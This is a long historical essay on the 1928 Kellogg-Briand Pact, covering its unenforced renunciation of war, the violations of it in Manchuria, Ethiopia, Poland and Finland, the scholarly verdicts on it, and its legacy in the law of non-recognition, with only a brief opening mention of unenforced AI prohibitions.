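# The Kellogg-Briand Pact and whether outlawing war without enforcement mattered, with its use as a precedent for unenforced AI prohibitions

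## What did the pact say, and why did it have no enforcement?

The Kellogg-Briand Pact, or Pact of Paris, is a treaty of 27 August 1928 in which states renounced war as a way of pursuing their interests against one another. Officially titled the General Treaty for Renunciation of War as an Instrument of National Policy, it is commonly named after Frank Kellogg, the US Secretary of State, and Aristide Briand, the French Foreign Minister. Fifteen governments signed it in Paris, including those of the United States, France, Britain, Germany, Italy and Japan. Another 31 states had joined by the time it came into force on 24 July 1929, and the total later passed sixty. The pact sets no penalty for breaking it and names nobody to decide whether a state has done so. Nearly all the original signatories fought in the Second World War. The pact has since become the standard example of a worthless promise,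 though some lawyers see it as the start of the modern ban on conquest. This disagreement is relevant to AI because several proposed international prohibitions on AI also lack penalties.

### The law before 1928

Before the pact, going to war broke no general rule of international law. A state with a grievance, such as an unpaid debt or a disputed border, could press its claim by force, and other states had no legal standing to question the claim's merit. Bunck and Fowler (2019), in *The Kellogg-Briand Pact*, quote the reasoning from a 1904 legal treatise. According to the treatise, international law could not treat war as a punishment for wrongdoing because it had no power to enforce its decisions. It had to accept war, however just or unjust its origin, and regulate only the effects, so both sides had equal rights. The pact's drafters later rejected this inference from a lack of enforcement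 to a lack of prohibition.

Because both sides in a war had equal rights, a victor that annexed a province, or forced its enemy to cede it in a peace treaty, became its lawful owner. Neutral states also had to treat the belligerents alike, whoever had started the war. A neutral government that closed its markets to the attacker but kept them open to the victim violated this duty, so economic sanctions against an aggressor were close to unlawful for a state that wanted to stay out of the fighting.

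The League of Nations was the international body set up after the First World War. Its founding treaty, the 1919 Covenant, limited the right to go to war but did not abolish it. Members promised to take serious disputes to arbitration, to a court or to the League's Council, and to wait three months after the outcome before going to war. They also promised not to attack a state that complied with the result. But if the Council could not agree on a report, members were again free to act as they thought right. The Covenant provided sanctions only against members that went to war without following these procedures.

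Bunck and Fowler recount that the League of Nations Assembly debated in 1925 whether offensive war was an international crime, and concluded that under the Covenant it "unfortunately" was not and that this gap needed to be closed. An earlier attempt to close it, the Geneva Protocol of 1924, had failed when Britain refused to sign. In 1927 the Assembly declared all wars of aggression prohibited, and a Pan-American conference adopted a similar resolution early in 1928. Neither resolution provided for military or economic sanctions.

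### Two articles and one consequence

*Kellogg-Briand Pact 1928* (1928) has two substantive articles and a third on ratification. In Article I, the parties condemn the use of war to resolve international disputes and renounce it as "an instrument of national policy" in their dealings with each other. In Article II, they agree to use only peaceful means in seeking to settle any dispute, whatever its nature or origin.

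The articles do not define war, so a government could use force and call it something else, such as a reprisal. They do not mention aggression or self-defence. The Foreign Policy Association, an American research group, asked in 1928 whether Article II obliged states to settle their disputes at all, or only forbade settling them by non-peaceful means. The pact also has no expiry date or withdrawal procedure, which is unusual in a treaty.

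The pact's only consequence for a violator is in its preamble, which provides that a signatory that resorts to war "should be denied the benefits furnished by this Treaty" (Sage American History, *Pact of Paris, 1928*, 1928). The main benefit is the other parties' promise not to make war on that signatory. If state A attacks state B, state C no longer owes A that promise and may lawfully fight it. Because no state is required to act, the clause falls short of enforcement in the sense of a penalty that an agreement provides and assigns to someone to impose.

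### From Briand's offer to a treaty for all states

Briand first sought an American promise never to make war on France, a much smaller commitment than a world ban on war. France had lost 1.4 million soldiers in the First World War and still faced a Germany with more people and greater economic potential. The US Senate had declined to guarantee French security, so France had settled for alliances with smaller states such as Belgium, Poland and Czechoslovakia. Lindsay (2026) explains in *The 1928 Kellogg-Briand Pact to Outlaw War* that Briand worried the United States would insist on its neutral right to trade with Germany in a future war, perhaps to the point of fighting France over it. The American promise would remove that danger. Lindsay calls the offer a negative military alliance because the United States would not have to help France, only to refrain from opposing it.

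Briand made the offer in a public letter to the American people on 6 April 1927, the tenth anniversary of the American entry into the First World War. James Shotwell, a historian at Columbia University, had suggested the idea to him and helped draft the letter. The letter's phrase "outlaw war" came from the American peace movement. According to Lindsay, petitions urging President Calvin Coolidge to accept soon had more than two million signatures.

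Kellogg understood what Briand wanted and disliked it. In June 1927, State Department officials warned that the French draft looked like "a kind of perpetual alliance" and would make American neutrality in a European war very difficult. In the same memorandum, which Bunck and Fowler quote, they advised that if the United States had to go further than its existing treaties, it should propose a universal undertaking. William Borah, chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, had suggested the same in a speech that May. On 28 December 1927, Kellogg proposed that France and the United States invite all the principal powers to renounce war. A promise made to every country would give France no special claim on American goodwill, and Briand could hardly object in public to extending his own proposal to more countries. Kellogg's assistant secretary, William Castle, wrote gleefully in his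 diary that Briand was now out on a limb.

The governments came close to discussing enforcement in the notes they exchanged over the following months, which appear in the New Zealand parliamentary paper *United States Proposal for the Renunciation of War* (1928). France's alliances and its duties under the Covenant might require it to fight, so on 5 January 1928 it proposed to renounce only wars of aggression. Kellogg objected. On 21 January the French ambassador replied that his government had always been ready to denounce war as a crime and "to set up international sanctions" to prevent or repress it. In his answer of 27 February, Kellogg did not address sanctions. He argued that defining the aggressor and listing permitted wars would virtually destroy the treaty's value as a guarantee of peace.

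The pact had no enforcement terms because of American politics. Senators feared that any such term would commit the United States to military action, a fear that had also helped keep the country out of the League. According to one of his biographers, Borah was proud that the pact did not oblige anyone to apply sanctions. The administration also faced an election in November 1928 and wanted to satisfy the peace movement. Kellogg privately swore at the "god-damned pacifists", though he later came to believe in the treaty.

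Other governments had their own reasons to accept a short text. Germany told the Americans that it expected the pact to encourage general disarmament and the peaceful settlement of conflicting national interests, and saw no need for an express provision on violations. Canada welcomed the proposal and recalled that it had always opposed automatic sanctions under the Covenant. But Britain had promised to help uphold the Locarno treaties of 1925, which guaranteed Germany's western borders, and it wanted a written statement that a violator would lose the pact's protection. Kellogg had thought any such statement "wholly unnecessary", but on 23 June he put it into the preamble. Loss of protection was the only consequence the pact set for violators. The clause protected the enforcement arrangements of other treaties but added no new ones.

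### Levinson, Shotwell and the question of force

The American peace movement was divided over force. Salmon Levinson, a Chicago lawyer, had started the campaign for outlawry, which aimed to make war itself illegal. In 1917 he wrote that the world needed "not as now, laws of war, but laws against war". He largely created the American Committee for the Outlawry of War on his own, and according to OpEdNews, he also paid for much of it himself.

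Levinson came to believe that armed sanctions would corrupt the idea of outlawing war, because a war to punish war would still be a war, fought by the same armies and alliances, and any government planning an attack could claim to be punishing one. He compared war with duelling, which societies had abolished outright without distinguishing aggressive duels from defensive ones. He wanted to replace war with a code of international law and a court to apply it. Borah's Senate resolutions took the US Supreme Court as the model because it decides disputes between American states and relies on respect for its judgments, having no army of its own to enforce them.

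Shotwell had supported American membership in the League, and in 1924 he had worked on a plan under which a state that refused peaceful settlement would count as the aggressor and others could act against it. He saw a renunciation of war as a first step towards sanctions. The greatest practical obstacle to League sanctions was the United States. Under the old rules of neutrality, its merchants could go on supplying a blockaded aggressor, and its navy might protect them. A country that had solemnly condemned war as an instrument of *national* policy would find it awkward to defend that trade. The word "national" also left room for force on behalf of the international community.

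Levinson and Shotwell could both support a text that did not mention force. Levinson and Borah would have opposed a duty to impose sanctions, and the Senate very probably would have too. Shotwell, France and Britain would not have accepted a ban on collective force, because it would have contradicted the Covenant. Levinson could treat the treaty as the law he had asked for, while Shotwell could treat it as a starting point. Each was also credited as its originator. An essay in the Virginia Quarterly Review traced the pact to Shotwell, and according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Chicago Lawyer Has Five Point Plan for Peace*, Briand called Levinson its "real father".

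Even the pact's best-known modern defenders, the Yale law professors Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro, describe it as "purely destructive" in a passage that Bunck and Fowler quote. They mean that states gave up their principal means of settling disputes and put no new system in its place. Under the compromise, the treaty included neither Levinson's court nor Shotwell's sanctions. Borah relied on public opinion because he thought no government could carry on a war that public opinion opposed. The pact made no provision for what would happen if he was wrong.

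### What the governments did not give up

Before signing, several governments stated what they understood the pact to allow, and the broadest of these exceptions was self-defence. In a speech of 28 April 1928, which he repeated to the other governments in a note of 23 June, Kellogg said that every nation was free to defend its territory and "alone is competent to decide" whether circumstances required war to do so. He refused to define self-defence because an unscrupulous state could arrange events to fit a definition. The argument has some force, but leaving the term undefined made each state the judge in its own case. Hersch Lauterpacht, an international lawyer, objected in 1933 that it is self-contradictory to claim a legal right if no one else may evaluate the claim.

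Kellogg made many other concessions the same way, by interpreting the articles without changing them. Borchard (1929), an American critic of the treaty, pointed out that Kellogg had accepted nearly all the French qualifications, including exceptions for wars under the Covenant and the Locarno treaties. He rejected only the French demand that every state sign before the pact bound any of them.

Britain's understanding was vaguer. Austen Chamberlain, the Foreign Secretary, wrote on 19 May that "certain regions of the world", which he did not name, were of special and vital interest to British peace and safety, and that his government accepted the treaty only if it kept its freedom of action there. On 5 June, a member of the House of Commons asked for a list of those outside the Empire, and the government answered that it would be undesirable to add to its general statement (Hansard, 1928).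 Some observers thought Chamberlain meant Egypt, the Suez Canal and the Persian Gulf; others thought of Afghanistan. Quincy Wright, an American scholar of international law, read the claim narrowly, as a right to protect these places against attack that Britain would have to justify case by case, though Chamberlain's wording is hard to confine to that.

He defended the claim by citing "comparable interests" of the United States, evidently meaning the Monroe Doctrine, the American policy since 1823 of opposing European intervention in the Americas. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee later stated that the right of self-defence included the right to maintain the doctrine. No one had ever defined the doctrine's limits, so the exception had no clear limits. Argentina stayed out of the pact partly for this reason.

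None of these statements was a formal reservation that the other parties expressly accepted, and Takó (2023) finds that legal scholars still disagree over whether to class them as reservations or interpretative declarations. Their common effect matters more than the label. David Hunter Miller, an American lawyer who wrote an early book on the pact, held that the treaty meant whatever the parties agreed it meant. On that view, the pact forbade war as national policy but left each government to decide, at least initially, whether its own war was forbidden.

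### The Senate's vote and the two verdicts

The US Senate approved the treaty in January 1929 by 85 votes to 1. John Blaine of Wisconsin voted against it because of what he saw as a concession to British imperialism. Kellogg and Borah had kept out formal reservations, but the Foreign Relations Committee put a report on the record. It covered the Monroe Doctrine and also stated that the United States would have no obligation, express or implied, to punish or coerce a signatory that broke the pact. The Senate then turned at once to a bill providing $274 million for warships. Levinson saw no contradiction, and the Jewish Daily Bulletin's *Author of “Outlawry of War” Slogan Asks U. S. to Support Pact* reports that he agreed American naval strength had "no relation to the peace pact". Some of the senators who voted yes expected nothing from the treaty. Carter Glass of Virginia said he did not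 want anyone at home to think him simple enough to believe it was worth a postage stamp as a means to permanent peace.

Most later writers have sided with Glass. George Kennan called the pact childish, and Henry Kissinger called it meaningless. The historian Thomas Bailey also thought it dangerous, because it gave the public a false sense of security and in practice outlawed only declarations of war. Hathaway and Shapiro argue in *The Internationalists* (2017) that these critics have judged the treaty by the wrong result. They accept that it failed to stop the wars of the 1930s, but argue that by ending the legal right to make war, it started the shift to a world in which conquest is the exception.

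## What happened when signatories broke the pact, and did it make matters worse?

### The Soviet Union and China, 1929

The first dispute to test the pact began two weeks before it came into force. On 10 July 1929, Chinese authorities in Manchuria seized the Chinese Eastern Railway, which China and the Soviet Union ran jointly by treaty. Henry Stimson, Kellogg's successor as US Secretary of State, worked through five other powers to remind both governments of the pact they had signed. Both publicly promised not to go to war unless the other attacked. But border raids continued, and on 17 November a large Soviet force crossed the border and occupied two towns. *The Chinese Minister (C. C. Wu) to the Secretary of State* relayed the Chinese government's charge that Moscow was waging "undeclared but actual war". China asked the other signatories to take whatever measures were necessary under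 Article II.

The pact did not provide for any enforcement measures. On 2 December Stimson appealed to both sides to stop fighting and asked the other signatories to do the same. The notes are collected in a German volume, *Intervention der Ver. Staaten von Amerika im russisch-chinesischen Streitfall* (1931). Stimson wrote that the pact's "sole sanction" was the power of public opinion, and that it would weaken if governments let the fighting pass without protest. Thirty-seven states joined him or approved, but Japan declined. Germany expressed sympathy but sent no note because peace talks had already begun. The Netherlands agreed to write only to China because it had no diplomatic relations with Moscow, according to Papers Past's *Manchurian Dispute*.

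The Soviet government replied the next day that its army had acted in self-defence. It added that the United States, Britain or France would have invoked their own reservations to the pact if China had seized their property, and that these powers also kept armed forces in China. It correctly pointed out that the pact made no state or group of states its protector. Stimson could only answer that reminding a fellow signatory of its obligations was not an unfriendly act.

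Stimson later counted the episode as a success. In a speech of 8 August 1932, published in *Dokumente zur Anwendung des Kelloggpaktes, insbesondere im chinesisch-japanischen Streitfall* (1933), he noted that both sides had accepted a return to the earlier position and that the invaders had promptly withdrawn. The order of events is evidence against his view. The Red Army had routed the Chinese by the end of November, according to Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Chinese Railway Incident*, and by Moscow's account the Manchurian authorities had already accepted several of its conditions when the appeal arrived. The Soviet Union recovered its share of the railway by invading China and then had no reason to stay. China's own appeal achieved little. In March 1930, according to the Office of the Historian's *The Acting Secretary of State to the Minister in China (Johnson)* (1930), Washington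 suggested acknowledging a Chinese note of the previous December "for purposes of the record".

### Manchuria, 1931 to 1933

On the night of 18 September 1931, Japanese officers blew up a short stretch of a Japanese-owned railway near Mukden, blamed Chinese soldiers, and used the explosion as a pretext to occupy southern Manchuria. Four days later the American minister in China reported that the operation "must fall within any definition of war" and showed "utter and cynical disregard" of the pact. The State Department narrative in ibiblio's *Japanese Conquest of Manchuria 1931-1932* quotes his telegram. Hathaway and Shapiro misdate the invasion to 11 September in their exchange with reviewers of their book, published in Jackson, Gorman and colleagues' *Roundtable XXI-15* (2019).

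China took the matter to the League, and the League's Council invited the United States to discuss how the pact applied. Seven governments, including those of Britain, France and the United States, reminded China and Japan of their promises. Japan denied any territorial designs and said it would withdraw its troops as soon as possible. The Council recorded both statements in a resolution of 30 September, according to ibiblio's chronology. Japan kept advancing, and by early January 1932 it had removed the last Chinese administration in the south of the region.

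Stimson had few ways to put pressure on Japan. President Herbert Hoover would not back economic sanctions, and with the Depression at its worst they had little public support. *Mukden Incident*, by the Office of the Historian, explains that few people thought American interests in Manchuria justified military intervention. On 7 January 1932, in what became known as the Stimson doctrine, Stimson informed Japan and China that the United States did not intend to recognise "any situation, treaty or agreement" brought about by means contrary to the pact. If Japan forced China to sign Manchuria away, Washington would treat the document as void, which broke with the older law of conquest. Salmon Levinson helped to shape the idea, according to the political scientist Seva Gunitsky in War on the Rocks' *The False Dawn of International Law*. It suited Levinson's view of law because it withheld legal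 approval without using force.

Non-recognition failed at once in 1932, though it later became a general legal rule. Two days after Stimson's note, the British Foreign Office announced that it would not send a similar one. Britain asked only for confirmation that Japan would respect the "open door", meaning equal access for foreign trade, according to a telegram summarised in the Office of the Historian's *List of Papers*. The Wairarapa Daily Times' *China and Japan* (1932) reported that Japan's ambassador readily gave that assurance and again denied territorial ambitions. By then fighting was about to spread to Shanghai. A few weeks later Japan set up a puppet state, Manchukuo, in the territory it had taken.

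Stimson tried again in February, asking Britain for a joint statement invoking the pact. Britain did not adopt it, and he then set out his case in an open letter to Senator Borah. He argued that if other governments followed the American policy, no one could gain legal title by force, and China would eventually get back what it had lost. *All in Vanity*, an anonymous piece in The Harvard Crimson, mocked the State Department for discovering that "treaties have actually been violated".

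On 11 March 1932 the League Assembly unanimously adopted Stimson's policy of non-recognition on a British proposal, with Japan abstaining. A League commission under Lord Lytton reported that Japan's operations were not legitimate self-defence and that the new regime disregarded the wishes of the population. None of this slowed the Japanese army, which moved into the neighbouring province of Jehol in January 1933. That month the Japanese ambassador told Stimson that his country had no territorial ambitions south of the Great Wall, and Stimson reminded him that he had said the same of Manchuria a year earlier. The ambassador answered that no Japanese cabinet could compromise on Manchuria and survive. When the Assembly adopted the Lytton report on 24 February, the Japanese delegation walked out, and on 27 March Japan gave notice that it would leave the League.

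Washington considered an arms embargo that spring. Stimson's successor, Cordell Hull, thought an embargo on both countries would favour Japan, which made its own weapons while China imported them. He thought an embargo on Japan alone would probably lead it to seize shipments bound for China. Hull also refused to join any international embargo unless the other great powers gave guarantees against Japanese retaliation. Congress did not pass the embargo bill.

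Manchuria was a fair test of Borah's belief that no government could carry on a war against public opinion. In his August 1932 speech, Stimson still held that this sanction would be "irresistible" if the people of the world wanted it to work. Five days later his ambassador in Tokyo, Joseph Grew, reported that someone was deliberately building up public hostility in Japan to foreigners, especially Americans, to strengthen the army's hand. World opinion was about as united as Stimson could have hoped, but Japanese opinion mattered most to Japan's cabinet, and foreign disapproval had become one of the army's arguments. Japan held Manchuria until the Soviet Union drove it out in August 1945.

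In *Japan and Peace Pact*, Nitobe (1932) made the most considered Japanese objection to the doctrine. He asked whether it was fair to bind a signatory by an interpretation that appeared three and a half years after the signing and to which it might never have agreed. The pact does not mention recognition. But Stimson's note only announced what the United States would refuse to do, so it placed no new duty on Japan.

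### Ethiopia, 1935 to 1938

Italy invaded Ethiopia on 3 October 1935 without declaring war. Both countries were parties to the pact, and in July Emperor Haile Selassie had asked the United States to help make Italy observe it. The US government replied that it was unwilling to believe either country would resort to force, and left the dispute to the League.

The League acted under its Covenant, which provided for sanctions. Within days the Council found that Italy had gone to war in breach of its obligations, and some fifty member states agreed. From 18 November most of them stopped lending Italy money, buying its goods, and selling it arms and certain materials such as rubber and tin. They did not cut off oil, coal or steel, and Britain left the Suez Canal open to Italian troopships. An oil embargo was difficult partly because American companies, outside the League's reach, could have supplied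 the oil. Britain and France also wanted Italy as a partner against Germany. In December their foreign ministers, Samuel Hoare and Pierre Laval, privately agreed on a plan to give Italy much of Ethiopia. When the plan leaked, public anger in Britain forced Hoare to resign, but public opinion had no such hold over Mussolini.

Italian troops entered Addis Ababa on 5 May 1936, and Italy announced the annexation four days later. The League ended its sanctions in July. The United States did not recognise Italy's conquest, but Britain and France did in 1938, still hoping to separate Mussolini from Hitler. Both had voted for the non-recognition resolution of March 1932.

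The invasion of Ethiopia complicates the usual explanation that the pact failed because it had no penalties. The League of Nations Covenant had penalties and a body to trigger them, and the League found Italy to be the aggressor, but Italy still conquered Ethiopia, as Japan had conquered Manchuria despite the pact. In both cases, no group of states was willing to make the sacrifices needed to stop the invader. A penalty clause in the pact might have made such a group easier to assemble, but it could not have made states willing to act.

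### Poland and Finland, 1939

By 1939 the invaders were putting less effort into their excuses. On 22 August Hitler told his commanders that he would supply a propaganda reason for starting the war, plausible or not, because nobody would later ask the victor whether he had told the truth. The SS then staged attacks on the German side of the Polish border. On 1 September Germany invaded Poland without declaring war, and Hitler told the Reichstag that German troops were returning fire. Britain and France declared war two days later because of their commitments to Poland, since the pact allowed them to fight but did not require it.

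Soviet troops entered eastern Poland on 17 September. Moscow argued that its treaties with Poland no longer applied because the Polish state had ceased to exist. On 30 November the Soviet Union attacked Finland and set up a puppet government in a border town. Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, then told the League that his country was not at war with Finland, since it had peaceful relations with that government. The Assembly found that the Soviet Union had broken both the Covenant and the pact, and on 14 December the League expelled it. Finland still had to give up about a tenth of its territory the following March.

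### The verdict of failure

Ian Kershaw, a historian of modern Europe, has called the pact "singularly vacuous" and a dead letter from the moment of signing. *How Not to End War* (Glennon, 2017) includes the first phrase among verdicts from several generations of historians, and the 1930s provide much evidence for them. Every major belligerent of the Second World War was a party to the pact. By the end of 1939 Japan, Italy, Germany and the Soviet Union had each invaded at least one other party. In none of the cases above is there good evidence that the pact prevented an attack, delayed one or made an invader withdraw. The pact's one stated consequence for violators, losing its protection, did not deter them. Non-recognition, the consequence that Stimson added, left Japan in possession of Manchuria, and the two leading League powers abandoned non-recognition over Ethiopia. Gunitsky points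 out that, by Hathaway and Shapiro's own count, states conquered territory almost as often in the twenty years after the pact as in the century before it.

Hathaway and Shapiro do not dispute this part of the record. In their exchange with the reviewers, they write that the pact could not work by itself and that fulfilling its promise took another world war and 70 million lives. They disagree with Kershaw about the pact's effect on the law.

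Governments cited the pact in 1929, 1931, 1932, 1935 and 1939, so "dead letter" is too strong in one respect. The states they accused replied that they were acting in self-defence, that there was no "war", or that the victim was no longer a state. None of them defended its invasion by claiming the old right to make war whenever it chose. These denials were easy to make and saved nobody. They are also the evidence for the first of several charges that the pact did harm.

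### Undeclared war

Since the pact renounced "war", a government that wanted to fight had a reason to avoid the word. In February 1933 China's acting prime minister, T. V. Soong, complained that Japan was carrying on a war "to all intents and purposes" without having declared one (*Japanese Reply*, Taranaki Daily News, 1933). Carroll Quigley, an American historian, later argued that the signatories had blurred the legal line between war and peace by renouncing war and then fighting undeclared ones. Stephen Wertheim, a reviewer in the roundtable, thinks that if the Axis had won, outlawry would have produced only undeclared wars of conquest "shorn of legal constraint".

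Much of the law that protected prisoners and neutral shipping was written to apply in a state of war. In August 1937, a month after Japan began its full-scale invasion of China, the Japanese army ministry told commanders there that they need not apply all the treaty rules on land warfare, and discouraged them from using the term "prisoner of war". If the pact gave governments a reason to deny that they were at war, it could have made their wars crueller.

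But undeclared war was common long before the pact. J. F. Maurice, a British officer, reviewed the conflicts of 1700 to 1870 for the War Office and found that more than a hundred began without a declaration and fewer than ten with one. In 1923, five years before the pact, Italy bombarded and occupied the Greek island of Corfu and denied that this was an act of war.

In the best-documented case from the 1930s, Japanese ministers considered declaring war on China in late 1937 but held back largely because American neutrality law would then have stopped arms sales and loans to Japan. China, which needed foreign supplies even more, also made no declaration until December 1941. Those neutrality laws did not yet exist in 1931, so the pact is more likely to have influenced Japan's choice of words over Manchuria. But that is an inference from Japan's public statements, and showing that ministers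 avoided the word "war" because of the pact would require cabinet or army papers.

Avoiding the word "war" also gave states little legal protection. Article II requires peaceful means whatever a government calls its actions, and the League found in 1935 that Italy was at war even without a declaration. Even Nitobe, who defended Japan, thought that a commitment to use only peaceful means had to rule out everything "to all intents and purposes warlike". The drafters could have reduced the problem by renouncing force, a broader term than war.

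### Carl Schmitt's objection

Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who joined the Nazi party in 1933, thought the exceptions were the treaty's real content. Wertheim quotes his judgment that the pact "does not outlaw war, but sanctions it". Since each government judged for itself when its exceptions applied, a strong state could invoke one whenever it wanted to fight, while an enemy that did the same would become a lawbreaker. Schmitt concluded that the ban gave powerful states a further advantage, because they could now wage war in the name of law.

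The cases offer Schmitt some support. When Stimson appealed to the Soviet Union and China in 1929, American marines were fighting rebels in Nicaragua, though at the request of its government. The British and American exceptions had no clear limits. The Soviet reply of 1929 made much the same complaint as Schmitt, though from the opposite end of the political spectrum. Hathaway and Shapiro note, according to Glennon, that Japan relied on Kellogg's assurances about self-defence in its later operations in China and suffered for it.

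Schmitt was right about the hypocrisy, but that does not show that the pact caused more war. Before 1928 a powerful state needed no exception to go to war, so having to produce an excuse constrained it slightly. In the largest wars of the 1930s, the exceptions mostly served states that wanted to overturn the existing order, including Schmitt's Germany.

His argument is stronger on who decides what counts as self-defence. Kellogg had left that to each nation's own judgment, and Stimson told his audience in 1932 that any state using self-defence as a mask "would soon be unmasked". Within a few months of that speech, the Lytton commission rejected Japan's claim of self-defence, but Japan kept Manchuria. An independent judgment was possible even though the pact did not provide for one, but nobody was prepared to act on it.

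Hathaway and Shapiro concede some of the long-run criticism. They write in their book that outlawing war has replaced wars between states with wars within them, and they warn that growing reliance on the self-defence exception could leave the ban with little effect. In the roundtable, they accept that they could have written more about American conduct, and explain that they gave more space to the system's successes because its violations are already well known.

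### Did the ban freeze old conquests and provoke new ones?

In 1928 Britain and France held vast empires that they had taken by force, and the United States had expanded across a continent. The pact forbade future wars but left these gains in place. Hathaway and Shapiro accept that this was part of its appeal to Western powers. Wertheim goes further. He argues that the great powers tried to freeze their gains by outlawing war, and suggests that if the pact had any direct effect, it was to spur Germany, Japan and Italy to seize empires of their own before it was too late. He draws on *The Wages of Destruction*, in which the economic historian Adam Tooze shows that the Axis leaders feared falling permanently into the second rank unless they gambled on rapid conquest. Hathaway and Shapiro answer several of Wertheim's criticisms in Jackson and colleagues, but not this one.

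The resentment is well documented. In December 1918 Konoe Fumimaro, later Japan's prime minister, published an essay urging his country to reject a peace centred on Britain and America. He argued that British and American pacifism suited powers that already had all the land they wanted. He wrote this ten years before the pact and before the League existed, so the pact could have fed the grievance but did not create it.

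Evidence that the pact made anyone hurry is much weaker. In a secret directive of 30 December 1934, Mussolini wrote that he had to act quickly over Ethiopia because it was strengthening its army, so time was working against Italy. Hitler told his military chiefs on 5 November 1937 that Germany had to take land by 1943–45 at the latest, since other countries would by then have caught up in armaments. He did not mention the pact. Both men were in a hurry, as Tooze's argument would predict, but the reasons they gave were military.

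This charge is also in tension with the verdict that the pact failed. Leaders who thought the pact worthless had no reason to rush to act before it took hold. Wertheim can resolve this by treating the pact as one sign of a wider Anglo-American order that was closing to newcomers, which is probably the best version of his argument. But then the power behind that order alarmed the Axis, and they would have had much the same reason to hurry without the pact. Wertheim himself says his story makes "as much sense" as the one in *The Internationalists*, which is a fair assessment.

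### False security

According to War on the Rocks, many realists, who explain world politics mainly by power, believe the pact was either meaningless or made things worse. Thomas Bailey made a version of the second argument when he charged that the pact created a false sense of security. People who believed a treaty had abolished war would see less need for armies and alliances, and would recognise a threat like Hitler too late.

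The pact could have done damage only if it led governments or voters to prepare less for war, and government decisions from that time give little sign that it did. Immediately after approving the treaty, the US Senate took up a bill for new warships. In France, whose foreign minister had first proposed the pact, parliament voted the money for the Maginot Line of border fortifications in January 1930. Britain did run down its forces on an official assumption that it would fight no major war for ten years, but the cabinet had adopted that rule in 1919 and made it self-renewing in July 1928, a month before the signing. Ministers dropped it in March 1932, after the fighting in Manchuria and Shanghai. The pact's effect on public opinion is harder to trace. Some voters may well have believed it would protect them, but dread of another war like the last one would have made rearmament unpopular anyway.

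Stimson worried about a different harm, the loss of faith in other efforts for peace. In his 1932 speech he said that if the pact were only a set of pious declarations which gave the parties no rights against one another, it would be "worse than a nullity", because its failure would destroy the world's faith in those other efforts. He rejected that reading of the pact, but the danger exists even if he was right. When the strongest signatories openly break a treaty that nearly every state has signed, the next promise could easily become harder to believe.

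After Italy invaded Ethiopia, some states lost faith in the League Covenant, which, unlike the pact, provided for sanctions. In July 1936 the foreign ministers of seven smaller European states, including the Netherlands, Sweden and Switzerland, announced that they could no longer treat League sanctions as a firm obligation while others applied the Covenant so incompletely.

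## What did the pact change in international law?

Hathaway and Shapiro mainly argue that the pact changed the law. In Jackson and colleagues, they write that it made it legal for neutral states to impose economic sanctions on a belligerent, made it possible to treat aggression as a crime, and ended gunboat diplomacy, the use of armed threats to extract agreements from weaker states. They call these changes "a direct result of the Pact". Governments, lawyers and judges did cite the pact in the early stages of these changes. But the rules in force today rest on the UN Charter of 1945 and mostly do not mention the pact, so how much credit it deserves depends partly on how much it influenced the Charter.

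### Refusing to recognise conquest

The League Assembly's resolution of 11 March 1932 turned Stimson's policy into a duty for League members, declaring it "incumbent upon" them not to recognise any situation, treaty or agreement brought about by means contrary to the Covenant or the pact. Japan and China abstained, China only because its delegate had no instructions yet. Three days later the House of Commons heard that abstentions counted as absences, so the resolution had "the full effect of unanimity" (Hansard, 1932).

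The Assembly also relied on Article 10 of the Covenant, in which League members had already promised to respect and preserve one another's territorial integrity. On 16 February, twelve members of the League Council had told Japan that no member ought to recognise a change made in disregard of that article. A review of *The Internationalists* (2018) in the American Journal of International Law cites the political scientists Gary Goertz, Paul Diehl and Alexandru Balas, who say the norm against conquest developed over many years and count Article 10 among its sources.

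Hathaway and Shapiro argue that without the pact, Stimson would have had no reason to refuse recognition. But in May 1915, when Japan was pressing its Twenty-One Demands on China, Secretary of State William Jennings Bryan told both governments that the United States would not recognise any agreement that impaired American treaty rights or China's territorial integrity. Stimson reused much of Bryan's wording in the first half of his note and added the pact in the second. Because nearly every state had joined the pact, it gave him a reason that applied everywhere, while Bryan had been protecting American interests in one country.

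For some years governments treated non-recognition as a policy they could drop. In 1938 a member of the House of Commons asked the Prime Minister, Neville Chamberlain, whether Britain still accepted the 1932 resolution as an international obligation. Hansard's *League of Nations* records his answer that Britain adhered to the principle, but that the government was entitled to consider the facts and the need to protect British interests when applying it. Britain recognised Italy's conquest of Ethiopia the same year. The American republics had gone further on paper, writing non-recognition into two treaties in 1933. One was the work of Argentina's foreign minister, Carlos Saavedra Lamas, although Argentina had stayed out of the pact.

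The UN Charter does not mention non-recognition. The International Law Commission, the UN's expert body for drafting legal rules, returned to it in 1949. Its draft declaration on the rights and duties of states repeated the pact's phrase about war "as an instrument of national policy", added the Charter's ban on force, and included a duty not to recognise territory that another state had gained by breaking either rule. The General Assembly commended this draft without adopting it. It adopted the rule in its *Declaration on Principles of International Law concerning Friendly Relations* (1970), under which no state may recognise as legal any territorial acquisition that results from the threat or use of force. The declaration invokes the Charter but does not name the pact. It leaves valid agreements from before the Charter untouched, so it does not reopen older conquests.

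A General Assembly declaration is not a treaty. But in 1986, in Nicaragua's case against the United States, the International Court of Justice held that states that consented to this one could be understood to have accepted its rules as valid in themselves. In 2001 the International Law Commission included non-recognition in its articles on state responsibility, which set out what follows when a state breaks international law. Article 41 forbids states to recognise as lawful, or to help maintain, a situation created by a serious breach of a peremptory norm, which is a rule that states cannot waive by agreement, such as the ban on aggression.

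The Commission's commentary, reproduced in the United Nations' *Particular consequences of a serious breach of an obligation under this chapter*, traces the non-recognition rule from Stimson's note, which referred to the pact, through the March 1932 resolution to the 1970 declaration. It adds that even the victim's consent does not cure the breach, so a conqueror cannot gain valid title by making the defeated government agree. But other states should still accept routine acts that protect the inhabitants, such as the registration of births and marriages. The commentary calls collective non-recognition the "minimum necessary response" to such breaches and cites Kuwait in 1990, when the Security Council declared Iraq's annexation void and no state recognised it.

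Non-recognition is therefore the present-day rule whose origin in the pact is best documented. However, the Commission was looking for the first clear statement of the principle, and its account leaves open whether the principle would have developed without the pact.

### Taking sides without going to war

The change in neutrality law began as an inference, because the pact does not mention neutrality. If the pact took away the attacker's equal right to fight, neutral states no longer had a reason to treat both sides alike. Stimson made a similar argument in August 1932, when he said that governments should denounce as lawbreakers the states that went to war, instead of treating them like duellists. Two years later in Budapest, the International Law Association, a private society of lawyers, concluded that under the pact, if one signatory attacked another, the rest could deny the attacker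 the usual rights of a belligerent and send the victim money and weapons.

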